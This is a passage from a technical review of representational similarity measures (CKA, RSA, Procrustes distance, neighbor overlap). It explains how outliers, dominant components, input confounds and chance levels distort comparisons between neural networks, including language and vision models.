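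CKA is largely insensitive to this disagreement. The CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% of the value for pairs of vision models, while the corresponding figure for RSA was only 51–58%. Treating the CKA as evidence of a fully shared representation would therefore overestimate the agreement. CKA can be strict about the broad layout and lenient about everything else, so this result need not contradict Huh and colleagues' view that CKA is too strict.

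A CKA score dominated by a few principal components is easy to detect. Each component's share is its squared variance divided by the sum of the squared variances. If two or three components make up most of the total, the CKA is mainly a comparison of those. Removing them from both models and recomputing the score shows whether the models agree on anything else.

There is good reason to give the largest components the most weight, as CKA does, because they often carry what the network has learned and separate training runs tend to share them. Kornblith and colleagues found that two runs of the CIFAR-10 networks shared about ten dimensions in the layer before the classifier, matching the number of classes. But small components can matter too. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work by Ding and colleagues in which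 removing small components barely changed CKA but made classifiers trained on the representation significantly worse.

Linear CKA gives little weight to fine detail, so it also depends less on which images are sampled than CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel does. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) recomputed both on 500 random subsets of ImageNet and found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while the Gaussian version needed 30,000.

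### A few inputs can supply the largest direction

The largest component can come from a handful of unusual inputs rather than a property of the whole evaluation set. This discovery began with a puzzling result in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020), which used CKA to compare every pair of layers within an image network. In very wide or deep networks, a long run of consecutive layers had almost the same representation according to CKA. The run appeared as a bright square on a heatmap, which the paper called the block structure. Smaller networks also developed it when trained on less data.

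Within these blocks, the first principal component explained most of the variance. In that case, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two layers' first components, regardless of the other components. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component from each layer, the block almost disappeared. But when they compared two networks trained from different starting points, the layers inside one network's block did not resemble those inside the other's.

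A follow-up paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022), explained the block structure. Most images had small values on the first component, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. The images with these large values all had blue backgrounds for one network and white backgrounds for another with the same architecture and training data. In the first network, plain blue squares produced even larger activations than the photographs did, while plain white squares produced much smaller ones.

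Nguyen and colleagues tested whether these images caused the block by leaving the most extreme 10% out of the evaluation set. The block vanished in all three networks they examined, and in one of them removing 1% was enough. The networks were unchanged, so the high CKA between layers had depended on a small share of the inputs.

Dominant inputs inflate CKA between layers of one network because all the layers in the block place the same few images far from the rest. They can also hide similarity between separately trained networks, because each network may have different dominant images. If images with blue backgrounds dominate one network and images with white backgrounds dominate the other, CKA will be low even if both networks represent the remaining images in the same way.

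Plotting each input's position on the first component would reveal dominant inputs as a separate cluster far from the others. Another check is to drop the most extreme 1% and then 10% of inputs and see whether the CKA changes much. Switching to a Gaussian kernel or cosine similarity is not enough, because Nguyen and colleagues still found blocks with those versions, though weaker ones. Removing the dominant inputs eliminated the blocks each time.

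The layers in a block are partly redundant. The 2020 paper found that deleting some of them caused little loss of accuracy. But the network does not need the dominant component. In the 2022 paper, a penalty on any first component that explained more than 20% of the variance removed the blocks without reducing accuracy, and it made separate training runs more alike. A high CKA within a block therefore correctly identifies layers that add little, but it is poor evidence that they treat most inputs identically.

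### Large activations in language models

The experiments on dominant inputs used image networks trained on fairly small datasets. A language model could have the same problem if a few of its neurons take much larger values than the others. For example, if a layer has 4,000 uncorrelated neurons with equal standard deviations and one more with thirty times that standard deviation, the last neuron has 900 times the variance of any other but only 18% of the total variance. CKA squares the variances, so that neuron gets 99.5% of the weight (810,000 out of 814,000).

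A neuron's large values distort CKA only if they vary between inputs. If a neuron has the same huge value for every caption, centring removes it and CKA does not change. If the value is huge for some captions and small for others, those captions dominate the score. A constant huge value can still distort cosine similarity scores computed without centring, because it makes all the vectors point in nearly the same direction.

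Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) give some indirect evidence in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. Their models include language models of up to 4 billion parameters. They took 30 sets of representations of captioned photographs, subtracted each model's average vector, and rescaled every result to length 1. This increased neighbor overlap for every pair of models, and the trend held for other scores, including CKA. They suggest that subtracting the average may remove a dominant direction that differs between models.

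That explanation cannot account for the increase in CKA, because CKA already subtracts the average. The increase must come from the rescaling, which puts every input at the same distance from the average so that distant inputs no longer dominate. This fits the idea that distant inputs were hiding some agreement, but it doesn't show that a few very large activations were responsible. Someone comparing language models can check this by removing the neurons with the greatest variance and recomputing CKA.

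### Moving some inputs far away

Davari and colleagues worked out exactly what happens to CKA when part of a representation moves. Take a centred representation and make a copy of it. In the copy, leave a fraction ρ of the inputs where they are, with ρ at most one half, and move all the others a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|m\|^2}{s^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$$

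where m is the average representation of the inputs that stayed, s² is the average squared length of all the original representations, and PR is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². Once the moved group is far enough away, the gap between the groups accounts for almost all the variation in the copy. CKA then depends only on how strongly the original representation separates the same two groups, which is usually not much.

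The extreme case is a single outlier. Moving one input is equivalent, after centring, to moving all the others the opposite way, so ρ is 1/n. Suppose there are 1,024 inputs, the participation ratio is 10 and the outlier started at a typical distance from the average. As the outlier moves farther away, CKA approaches about 0.003, even though the two representations are identical for the other 1,023 inputs. The effect was the reverse in the four-input example, where CKA was almost 1 because both models placed input d far away, although they disagreed about the other three inputs.

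In the same setting, the outlier must move about 18 times the typical distance from the average, in a direction in which the other inputs do not vary, to lower CKA to 0.7. The required distance grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Davari and colleagues also found that a single image had to move quite far to lower CKA substantially on a real network.

Moving a large group of points changes CKA much sooner. In one experiment, 10,000 random points were drawn from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions, and one cube was slid away from the other. The distances within each cube stayed the same, and the cubes remained separate. CKA soon fell below 0.2, close to the limit of about 0.11 that the formula gives for this case. Gaussian versions of CKA also fell, except the narrow one, which depends mostly on short distances.

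Davari and colleagues took representations of 10,000 images from a network trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear classifier to them that was about 91% accurate. They then moved the representations of one class in a direction that did not cross any of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered representations dropped to about 0, but the same classifier remained more than 90% accurate on both. Such a shift could also have no effect on a network's next layer, if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of movement.

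CKA can be low even when two representations mostly agree. Moving a whole class far away in one of them changes the distances between that class and all the others, so a score meant to compare distances ought to fall. The low score is misleading only if it is used to judge whether the same information can be read out of both representations in the same way. A low score caused by a single outlier is harder to defend, since almost all the distances are unchanged and a reader would expect a score near 1.

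If CKA is high within each class or cluster but low overall, this suggests a shift between groups. Listing each input's distance from the average reveals outliers. To test directly whether the low CKA affects what can be read out, one can fit a linear classifier to one representation, align the other to it with a rotation, and test the classifier on the aligned representation.

Davari and colleagues do not reject CKA, and they note that these shifts may never arise in many applications. They are most concerned about models whose training is unknown or inconsistent, such as publicly released ones. Comparisons between language and vision models usually rely on such models.

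### Similarity that was already in the inputs

Two networks can also appear similar because of the inputs they were given, even if they have learned nothing in common. Two photographs of a blue sky have similar pixels, so an early layer of almost any network will give them similar representations. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls this confounding, because the similarity between inputs influences both models' Gram matrices and makes the matrices resemble each other.

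One experiment used CKA to compare the first layers of two pairs of networks on 20 CIFAR-10 images. The networks in the first pair were effectively random because heavy noise had been added to every parameter. The second pair was a network trained on ImageNet and a version of it further trained on CIFAR-10, which should have much in common. CKA was 0.99 for the random pair and 0.95 for the trained pair. The small sample could have inflated both scores somewhat, but that would not explain why the random pair scored higher.

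The correction starts with a table of similarities between the raw inputs. For each model, it subtracts the multiple of this table that best fits the model's Gram matrix. It then removes the negative eigenvalues from what remains, so that the result is a valid Gram matrix, and computes CKA as usual. The corrected score was 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, which is the expected order.

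In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how often the score was clearly above the scores for pairs of random networks. The proportion, averaged over the network's blocks, rose from 0.24 to 0.5 after the correction. In the deepest blocks, neither the original nor the corrected score could distinguish the trained pairs from the random ones. They suggest that the later layers really do differ because the two datasets contain such different classes.

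They also tested XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on 100 languages, with more data in English than in any other. They trained separate versions of it to judge the similarity of sentences in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and compared each version with the original on sentences in the same language. They expected the Russian version to differ most from the original because Russian was the least similar to English. But the rank correlation between CKA and each language's similarity to English was −0.231 before the correction and 0.717 after it. Four languages are a small sample, but the change of sign shows that comparing CKA values computed on different inputs can be very misleading.

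Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one that had memorised random labels and one that was untrained. The early layers of the three had fairly high CKA, even though their filters looked very different and were not equally useful for classification. Kornblith and colleagues had found that trained networks were much less similar to untrained ones than to each other. The two results are compatible because CKA can be lower between trained and untrained networks and still be high enough to mislead someone who sees only that score.

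Similarity among the inputs themselves inflates CKA, especially in early layers. An untrained network with the same architecture can serve as a baseline. If it scores almost as high as the trained one, the CKA score is weak evidence that training made the representations similar. Another check is to compute CKA between each model's representation and the raw inputs.

Cui and colleagues defend plain CKA for comparisons on a single kind of data, such as networks trained on the same dataset from different starting points. They expect the corrected and uncorrected scores to support similar conclusions in these cases. In some neuroscience studies, input similarity is part of what researchers want to measure, so removing it would be a mistake. The correction also assumes that input similarity is an additive term in each Gram matrix, which may not be true of deeper layers.

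When comparing a language model with a vision model, there is no single table of input similarities to subtract, because one model receives words and the other receives pixels. Pixel similarity probably inflates the score less than it does between two vision models, but it could still raise the score if photographs with similar colours tend to have captions with similar words.

### Training a network to change its CKA

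Davari and colleagues tried to change a network's CKA scores without changing its behaviour, which should be hard if CKA tracks what a network does. They started with a CIFAR-10 network that was 85.9% accurate and trained it further to keep its original outputs while making the CKA values between its layers match a chosen target.

| Target for CKA between layers | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, Gaussian CKA |
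|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| High between first and last layers | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| High between all layers | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Low between all layers | 85.4% | 84.3% |

Researchers made the heatmap of CKA values look like a Christmas tree, a carrot or a sword, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In another test, they gave wide networks with a block structure the heatmap of a narrow network, which changed accuracy by at most about half a percentage point.

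When Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of a network trained for high CKA between all layers, part of one class had moved far away from everything else. This is the same change the theorem uses, though the network wasn't explicitly trained to make it. Moving a few inputs far away was enough to produce the desired scores, so most of the representation didn't have to change.

These results show that a network's accuracy places little constraint on the CKA between its layers. Ordinary training does not reward such distortions, so the results do not show that it produces them. The experiment also compared layers within one network, so it is less direct evidence about comparisons between two models. Still, it shows that a large difference in CKA does not imply a large difference in behaviour.

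More recent work uses CKA as a training signal. An ensemble, a group of networks whose results are combined, works better if its members have learned different things. *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA* (2024) uses CKA to measure how different the members are. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained image networks one after another and penalised each new network for high CKA with an earlier one.

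Yunis's results partly support CKA. Yunis trained the networks on ImageNet, combined their representations, and fitted a linear classifier to them for CIFAR-100, a different set of photographs with 100 classes. Accuracy was 29.8% for an ensemble of ordinary networks and 35.7% for the ensemble trained to have low CKA. At least some of the decrease in CKA must have reflected useful differences in what the networks represented, because the ensemble would have learned nothing new if the penalty had only pushed a few inputs far away.

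An earlier experiment in the same thesis also supports CKA. Yunis tried to make the networks differ by preventing each one from using the main directions in the weights of the previous ones. The weights differed as intended, but CKA between the networks was about the same as between ordinary ones. The classifier's accuracy was also nearly the same, at 30.4%. The networks had probably learned much the same features in a different arrangement, as CKA correctly indicated.

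Lower CKA came with more useful diversity in the image networks, but this benefit did not extend to language models. Yunis trained small Transformers on children's stories and tested how well they predicted text from Simple English Wikipedia. None of the versions with a CKA penalty did better than an ensemble of ordinary models.

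## What RSA and Procrustes add, and where they mislead

RSA and the Procrustes score each avoid one of CKA's weaknesses. Spearman RSA uses only ranks, so a single distant input has limited influence. The Procrustes score weights each direction by its variance, while CKA weights it by the variance squared. Both scores can still be high for models that have little in common.

*Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced RSA to connect brain recordings, behaviour and computational models, three branches of neuroscience with no common unit of measurement. An electrode records single cells, a brain scanner measures blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue, and nobody can say which cell corresponds to which cube. RSA can still compare them because it needs only a table of pairwise dissimilarities from each recording, which neuroscientists call a dissimilarity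 matrix.

### Choices that change an RSA score

The result of RSA depends first on the measure of dissimilarity. Suppose a model with two neurons represents a faint photograph of a dog as (1, 0), a bright photograph of the same dog as (5, 0), and a faint photograph of a truck as (0, 1).

| Dissimilarity | Faint dog, bright dog | Faint dog, faint truck | Bright dog, faint truck |
|---|---|---|---|
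| Euclidean distance | 4 | 1.41 | 5.10 |
| Cosine distance | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine distance after centring | 1.91 | 0.20 | 1.98 |

Cosine distance pairs the two dogs, while Euclidean distance pairs the two faint photographs. Centring moves the origin, after which cosine distance also pairs the faint photographs. All three measurements are valid, but a second model could match the first on one and not another.

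This also happens with real data. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) reviews brain studies in which centring made clearly different dissimilarity matrices highly correlated, or the reverse. The best measure also varied between studies. The philosophical paper *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different measures identify different mechanisms, and that RSA provides no way to determine which of those mechanisms matters for recognising objects.

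The choice of measure sometimes makes little difference. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found similar results with Euclidean distance, with CKA, and with Spearman in place of Pearson correlation. More worryingly, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) applied Euclidean RSA to small networks trained to output two features, and found that two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even looked less like each other than like a network that computed only simple linear features. Euclidean distance gives the most weight to the features with the most variance, which may not be the features the networks share.

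Spearman correlation reduces the influence of distant inputs. In the four-input example, it gave 0.66 where Pearson gave 0.999. It helps much less when the inputs form large, well-separated groups. For example, two models might represent 50 photographs of animals and 50 of vehicles so that every distance within a group is shorter than every distance between the groups. Even if the models arrange the photographs inside each group in completely unrelated ways, the 2,450 pairs within groups have the lowest ranks in both models and the 2,500 pairs between groups have the highest, so Spearman RSA is about 0.75. Pearson RSA approaches 1 as the groups move farther apart.

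The same two models would score about 0 on the 50 animals alone. An RSA value therefore describes two models on a particular evaluation set, and a different set can give a completely different value.

### High RSA between networks that use different features

Dujmović and colleagues tested this dependence on inputs with two copies of VGG-16, an image network. They trained one to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and the other to classify the same photographs with one pixel added to each, whose position indicated the class. The second network classified photographs with the pixel perfectly but was near chance on those without it, so it evidently relied on the pixel and ignored the objects.

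Classes that the ordinary network represented as similar were given pixels that were close together. On marked photographs, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's geometry. On unmarked photographs, it was low in every version.

The method also worked with brain data. Dujmović and colleagues used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects, and added a small patch to the images the monkeys had seen. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unmodified images.

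The last experiment placed pixels using only the ordinary hierarchy of categories. Pixels for animate things were closer to each other than to those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. A network trained on these pixels matched human brain scans as well as one trained on natural photographs did. With randomly placed pixels, the match was significantly worse. This answers much of the objection that no natural dataset would place its features according to the geometry of the system under study. Colour or texture could have the same effect if they follow the hierarchy, which seems likely, since cats look more like dogs than like ships in most respects.

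Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that such features explain any published RSA result. Their criticism also faces a philosophical reply that goes back to a debate in the 1990s. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* describes how Paul Churchland proposed comparing two people's representations of an object by its position in each brain's space of activations. On a view of this kind, the relations among activations are the representation, so two systems with the same geometry share a representation whatever features produced it. But this view implies that the pixel network and the ordinary network share a representation on marked photographs and not on unmarked ones.

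CKA has the same problem, since it also compares distances. For language and vision models, a high RSA on a mixed set of photographs and captions could come almost entirely from both models separating animals from vehicles. Computing RSA within each category would show whether the models also agree on finer distinctions. If someone suspects a particular feature, such as brightness, they can build a dissimilarity matrix from that feature alone and check how much of the agreement it accounts for.

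RSA can also be low between networks that compute the same function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studied deep linear networks, in which the hidden layer can change without affecting the output. During a random walk among equivalent networks, RSA fluctuated unpredictably. It was stable only for solutions whose constraints fix the similarity matrix, and even then RSA was imperfect between networks that computed the same function under two different kinds of constraint.

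### Half a million distances from a thousand inputs

A dissimilarity matrix for 1,024 inputs has 523,776 separate entries, but they all come from 1,024 representations, so changing one representation changes 1,023 entries. The standard significance test for a correlation assumes independent observations. If it were applied to these entries, an RSA score of 0.003 would count as significant at the 5% level.

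The real margin of error can be more than twenty times larger than this test assumes. Suppose distances vary mainly because some inputs lie farther from the average than others. RSA then amounts to comparing two lists of 1,024 numbers, one list per model, giving each input's distance from the average. If the inputs were randomly re-paired, the RSA score would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.03, while the standard test assumes 0.0014. That test would therefore find a significant correlation, positive or negative, for about 93% of unrelated pairs of models.

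Kriegeskorte and colleagues avoided the problem by using randomisation and bootstrap tests. The randomisation test shuffles the inputs of one model, moving whole rows and columns of its matrix together, and recomputes RSA many times. Shuffling individual entries would be wrong because it destroys the dependence between them. The bootstrap test draws a new sample of inputs with replacement and recomputes the score. Pairs made of the same input drawn twice have to be left out, because their distance is 0 in both models and would inflate RSA.

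The randomisation test checks whether two models are related at all, so two models that share only the division into animals and vehicles would pass easily. The bootstrap gives the margin of error needed to say that model A is closer to model B than to model C.

### Turning Procrustes into a distance

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, wanted to analyse thousands of networks together. Many methods for doing this, such as clustering, work best with a true distance. A true distance is 0 only between representations that count as the same, and it is equal in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly.

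Subtracting a similarity score from 1 does not generally give a true distance. The Procrustes score is the cosine of the angle between two representations after the best rotation. If A and B are 30 degrees apart, B and C are 30 degrees apart, and A and C are 60 degrees apart, the scores are 0.87, 0.87 and 0.5. Subtracting them from 1 gives 0.13, 0.13 and 0.5, so the value for A and C is almost twice the sum of the other two, whereas a true distance can never exceed that sum.

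The remedy is to use the angle itself:

$$\theta=\arccos(\text{Procrustes score})$$

Williams and colleagues proved that this is a true distance. The proof relies on the fact that rotations and reflections leave lengths unchanged, and that performing two in a row gives another rotation or reflection. If one rotation aligns C with B and another aligns B with A, the two together give a possible alignment of C with A, and the best alignment is at least as good. Taking the arccosine also turns CKA into a true distance, since CKA is the cosine of the angle between two Gram matrices.

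Some similarity scores violate the triangle inequality in practice. In recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain, Williams and colleagues found violations for 14 of 1,128 pairs of regions with Spearman RSA, and for 17 with a score based on CCA. In the first layer of a large collection of image networks, the CCA score violated the inequality for about 10% of the pairs they sampled.

A true distance also limits how far apart two models can be when each has been compared only with a third. If models A and C both have a Procrustes score of 0.95 with model B, their score with each other is at least 0.80. But if both scores with B are 0.7, the score between A and C could be 0. Moderate agreement with one reference model therefore does not show that a group of models agree with each other.

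Williams and colleagues also used the distances to place 2,000 image networks in a Euclidean space. About 20 coordinates per network preserved the distances well. They could predict a network's test accuracy moderately well from these coordinates, even when they used only the first layer, which had the same architecture in every network.

### Variance, and what a decoder can read out

High-variance directions still dominate the Procrustes score, though less than they dominate CKA. If two models share a direction that accounts for 90% of the variance in each, their score is at least 0.9 even if no other direction matches.

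Two models can have a high Procrustes score and a low CKA. Suppose that each model has 10% of its variance in one direction that the other lacks, and the rest spread evenly over 1,000 directions that they share. With enough inputs to keep unrelated directions uncorrelated, the Procrustes score is 0.9 and CKA is 0.07.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connected both scores to the information that can be decoded from a representation. A linear decoder predicts some property of the inputs, such as whether a photograph shows an animal, from a weighted sum of neurons. One can choose a target value for every input, fit a decoder to each model with a penalty on large weights, and take the inner product of the two decoders' outputs. This inner product equals linear CKA when it is averaged over random targets that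 are uncorrelated between inputs and normalised like a cosine.

If the penalty is on the size of the decoder's output instead of its weights, the same calculation gives a version of CCA. This explains much of the disagreement between CKA and CCA. Reading out a low-variance direction takes large weights, which are penalized under CKA but carry no extra penalty under CCA.

The random targets are a limitation because most of them are meaningless labels, whereas people usually care about properties that similar inputs share. A high CKA therefore doesn't guarantee that two models are equally good for any particular task.

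For the Procrustes score, Harvey and colleagues proved an upper and a lower bound. Scale both representations to overall size 1. Let P be the distance that remains after the best rotation, so that P² is 2 minus twice the Procrustes score. Let D² be the average squared difference between the outputs of the two decoders. Then

$$\frac{P^4}{R}\;\le\; D^2\;\le\;\frac{4P^2-P^4}{R}$$

where R is the participation ratio of the difference between the two Gram matrices, and is at least 2. If P is small, D must be small too, so models that match closely under Procrustes have similar decoders on average. The converse only holds when R is small. A difference D of 0.1 guarantees a Procrustes score of at least 0.93 when R is 2, but only 0.5 when R is 100, where 0.1 is already half the largest possible difference.

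Harvey and colleagues conclude that Procrustes is the stricter measure, citing work by Cloos and colleagues in which high Procrustes scores came with high CKA in practice. The bounds don't guarantee that this will always happen. The example with scores of 0.9 and 0.07 is possible because CKA divides by the size of the decoders' outputs and D does not.

### Testing the scores against each other

Since the scores disagree, several groups have tried to find out which one best tracks differences that matter. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model that fills in masked words. They started with the smallest components and continued until the layer was less similar to the original than the last layer of a BERT trained from another random seed.

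With CKA, this required removing 97% of the components, leaving about 23 of 768. By then, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the layer to detect the sentiment of film reviews had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. With Procrustes, it required removing about 85%, and accuracy fell to 70%. With PWCCA, the version of CCA that weights directions, it required removing about 55%, and accuracy fell to 75%.

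PWCCA did badly on the opposite test, which was whether a score ignores differences between seeds. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one BERT was less similar to layer 7 of another than to any other layer of its own network. CKA ranked the second BERT's layer 7 as a better match than the first BERT's own layers 4 and 10. Procrustes ranked it above only those layers that were four or five steps away.

Ding and colleagues then replaced these intuitions with a measurement. In each set of representations, they took the most accurate one as the reference. For each of the others, they computed its dissimilarity to the reference and the difference in accuracy, then calculated the rank correlation between these two quantities. The table gives the results for language models.

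| What varied, and the accuracy in question | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer; sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components; sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed; sentences that defeat word matching | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds; antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both training seeds; numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes had the highest average, 0.58 against 0.56 for CKA, and was never far behind the best measure. The third row is also evidence against the idea that a good score should ignore seeds. Fine-tuned models that differed only in seed ranged from 0 to nearly 60% accuracy on the difficult sentences, and all three scores, computed from representations of ordinary sentences, partly tracked these differences. None of the scores was much use in the last two rows or for image networks on corrupted photographs.

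The largest comparison is the *ReSi* benchmark (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), which covers 24 similarity scores, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether models with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a score can distinguish groups of networks that were trained differently: with correct or random labels, with or without a shortcut that leaks the label, and with training data altered to different degrees. The last checks whether similarity falls as the distance between layers grows.

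In the table below, the first number in each cell is for BERT on film reviews and the second is for an image network, ResNet18, on 100 ImageNet classes. The neighbor score is the Jaccard version, which divides the number of shared neighbors by the number of inputs on either list. The middle three rows show how well the score separated the groups, where 1 is perfect, and the other rows show rank correlations.

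| Test | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | Neighbors (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.23 / 0.06 | −0.14 / 0.21 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Altered training data | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.98 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
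| Order of layers | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language models but eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks. The Jaccard score was best for vision models. Procrustes was consistently in the top half, and RSA did not stand out. Small details had large effects. For example, rescaling the representations to the same overall size before the Procrustes fit changed one correlation between the Procrustes score and differences in predictions from −0.18 to 0.63.

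Small differences between these correlations mean little. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which reran the benchmark to test new scores for whole networks, notes that each setting has 45 pairs of models. Those pairs all come from the same ten models, so, like the entries of a dissimilarity matrix, they are not independent. The paper also describes performance as "very task-dependent".

The debate about convergence concerns networks with different training objectives, but neither benchmark compares them. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Measuring the Measures*, which compares 35 vision models from six families, including networks trained with and without labels. For each score, they measured how far similarity within families exceeded similarity between families, in units of the typical spread. RSA separated the families best (3.95), followed by a score that matches individual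 neurons (3.59), Procrustes (3.03) and plain linear regression (2.02). They did not test CKA or neighbor overlap.

This ranking assumes that networks from different families represent things differently. If they have converged, the best score is one that fails to separate them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. It limits how much any such benchmark can help here, because using it to choose a score requires already knowing whether the models have converged.

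### Which score for which question

No score wins across the tests, so the choice has to follow from the claim.

| Question | Suitable score | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Do the models share the broad layout of the inputs? | Linear CKA | Whether a few components or inputs supply most of the score |
| Do they rank pairs of inputs by distance in the same way? | Spearman RSA | Whether agreement remains within each category |
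| Can a rotation lay one whole representation on the other? | Procrustes score, or its angle for comparing many models | The share of variance in the largest directions |
| Do they agree on which inputs are most alike? | Neighbor overlap | Whether the result holds for other values of k |
| Can one read the same property out of both? | A decoder trained for that property | Accuracy on new inputs |

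The last row requires a decoder because every similarity score averages over properties that may not matter. Even similar decoding does not establish that two networks work the same way. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* found that it can come from small, unrepresentative groups of neurons.

Neither neighbor overlap nor CKA is enough on its own to show that models converge on one geometry, because neighbor overlap is too weak a test and a few directions can too easily dominate CKA. Using a Procrustes score alongside neighbor overlap would cover both the overall fit and the local detail. Researchers should choose the scores before seeing the results, because with 24 to pick from, one will probably show a trend.

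## Finding the chance level: width, layer search and preprocessing

Two models with nothing in common rarely score 0. We can estimate what they would score by shuffling the inputs of one model, as in the randomisation test for RSA, so that model A's vector for a dog is paired with model B's vector for a bridge. The shuffle preserves each model's geometry but destroys any correspondence between the two. The chance level is the average score over all possible shuffles. On 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01 for neighbor overlap with ten neighbors, but it can exceed 0.2 for CKA between real language and vision models.

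The chance level of CKA also tends to rise as models grow. Larger models are usually more capable, so a rising chance level can look like convergence.

### Why unrelated models score above 0

Neighbor overlap has the simplest chance level. After a shuffle, model B's ten neighbors of an input are a random ten of the other 1,023 inputs. Each of model A's ten neighbors has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being among them, so the expected overlap is k/(n−1), or 0.0098. This value doesn't depend on the models, so it is the same for a model with 500 neurons and one with 5,000. Scores from individual shuffles also stay close to this average. If the overlaps for the 1,024 inputs were independent, the score would typically differ from 0.0098 by only about 0.001.

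The chance level of linear CKA does depend on the models. CKA multiplies the two centred Gram matrices entry by entry, and the diagonal entries of each matrix are the squared lengths of the vectors. Squared lengths are positive whichever inputs a shuffle puts together, so their products add up instead of cancelling. Averaged over all shuffles, the numerator of CKA is the sum of K's diagonal times the sum of L's diagonal, divided by n−1. Dividing by the sizes of the matrices gives the formula that Shi and colleagues use, which statisticians worked out in the 1990s for an equivalent score:

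$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{chance}}=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

PR is the participation ratio, or effective dimension, and λᵢ is the variance along the ith principal component. If a representation varies equally along 50 directions and no others, its participation ratio is 50. If one direction holds nearly all the variance, the ratio is close to 1. A representation with one component of variance 10 and ten of variance 1 each varies along eleven directions, but its participation ratio is 20²/110, or about 3.6.

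Suppose two models each have an effective dimension of 100. Their chance CKA on 1,024 inputs is 100/1,023, or about 0.10. If both have an effective dimension of 400, it is about 0.39, and if one has 100 and the other 400, it is about 0.20. A CKA of 0.39 would therefore be good evidence of agreement if both effective dimensions were 100, but no evidence if both were 400.

| Score | Chance level | Value for 1,024 inputs |
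|---|---|---|
| Neighbor overlap | k/(n−1) | 0.0098 for k = 10 |
| Linear CKA | √(PR_A PR_B)/(n−1) | 0.10 or 0.39 for effective dimensions of 100 or 400 |
| Procrustes score | Roughly 0.85√(D/n) for D equally strong directions, if D is well below n | About 0.26 for D = 100 |
| RSA | 0 | 0 |
| Debiased CKA | 0 | 0 |

RSA has a chance level of 0 because a correlation subtracts the average dissimilarity before comparing the two lists of dissimilarities. The Procrustes score has a fairly high chance level because fitting the best rotation always produces some accidental match. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* proves that the usual estimate of the Procrustes angle can be unreliable when there are many dimensions and few inputs, and proposes a corrected estimator.

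In the extreme case of a very narrow Gaussian kernel, CKA is close to 1 for any two models, because every input resembles only itself and both Gram matrices are nearly the identity matrix. With a width of 0.1, Gröger and colleagues found raw scores near 1.0 for real language and vision models, but for most pairs these scores were no higher than those after shuffling.

### Wide models and small evaluation sets

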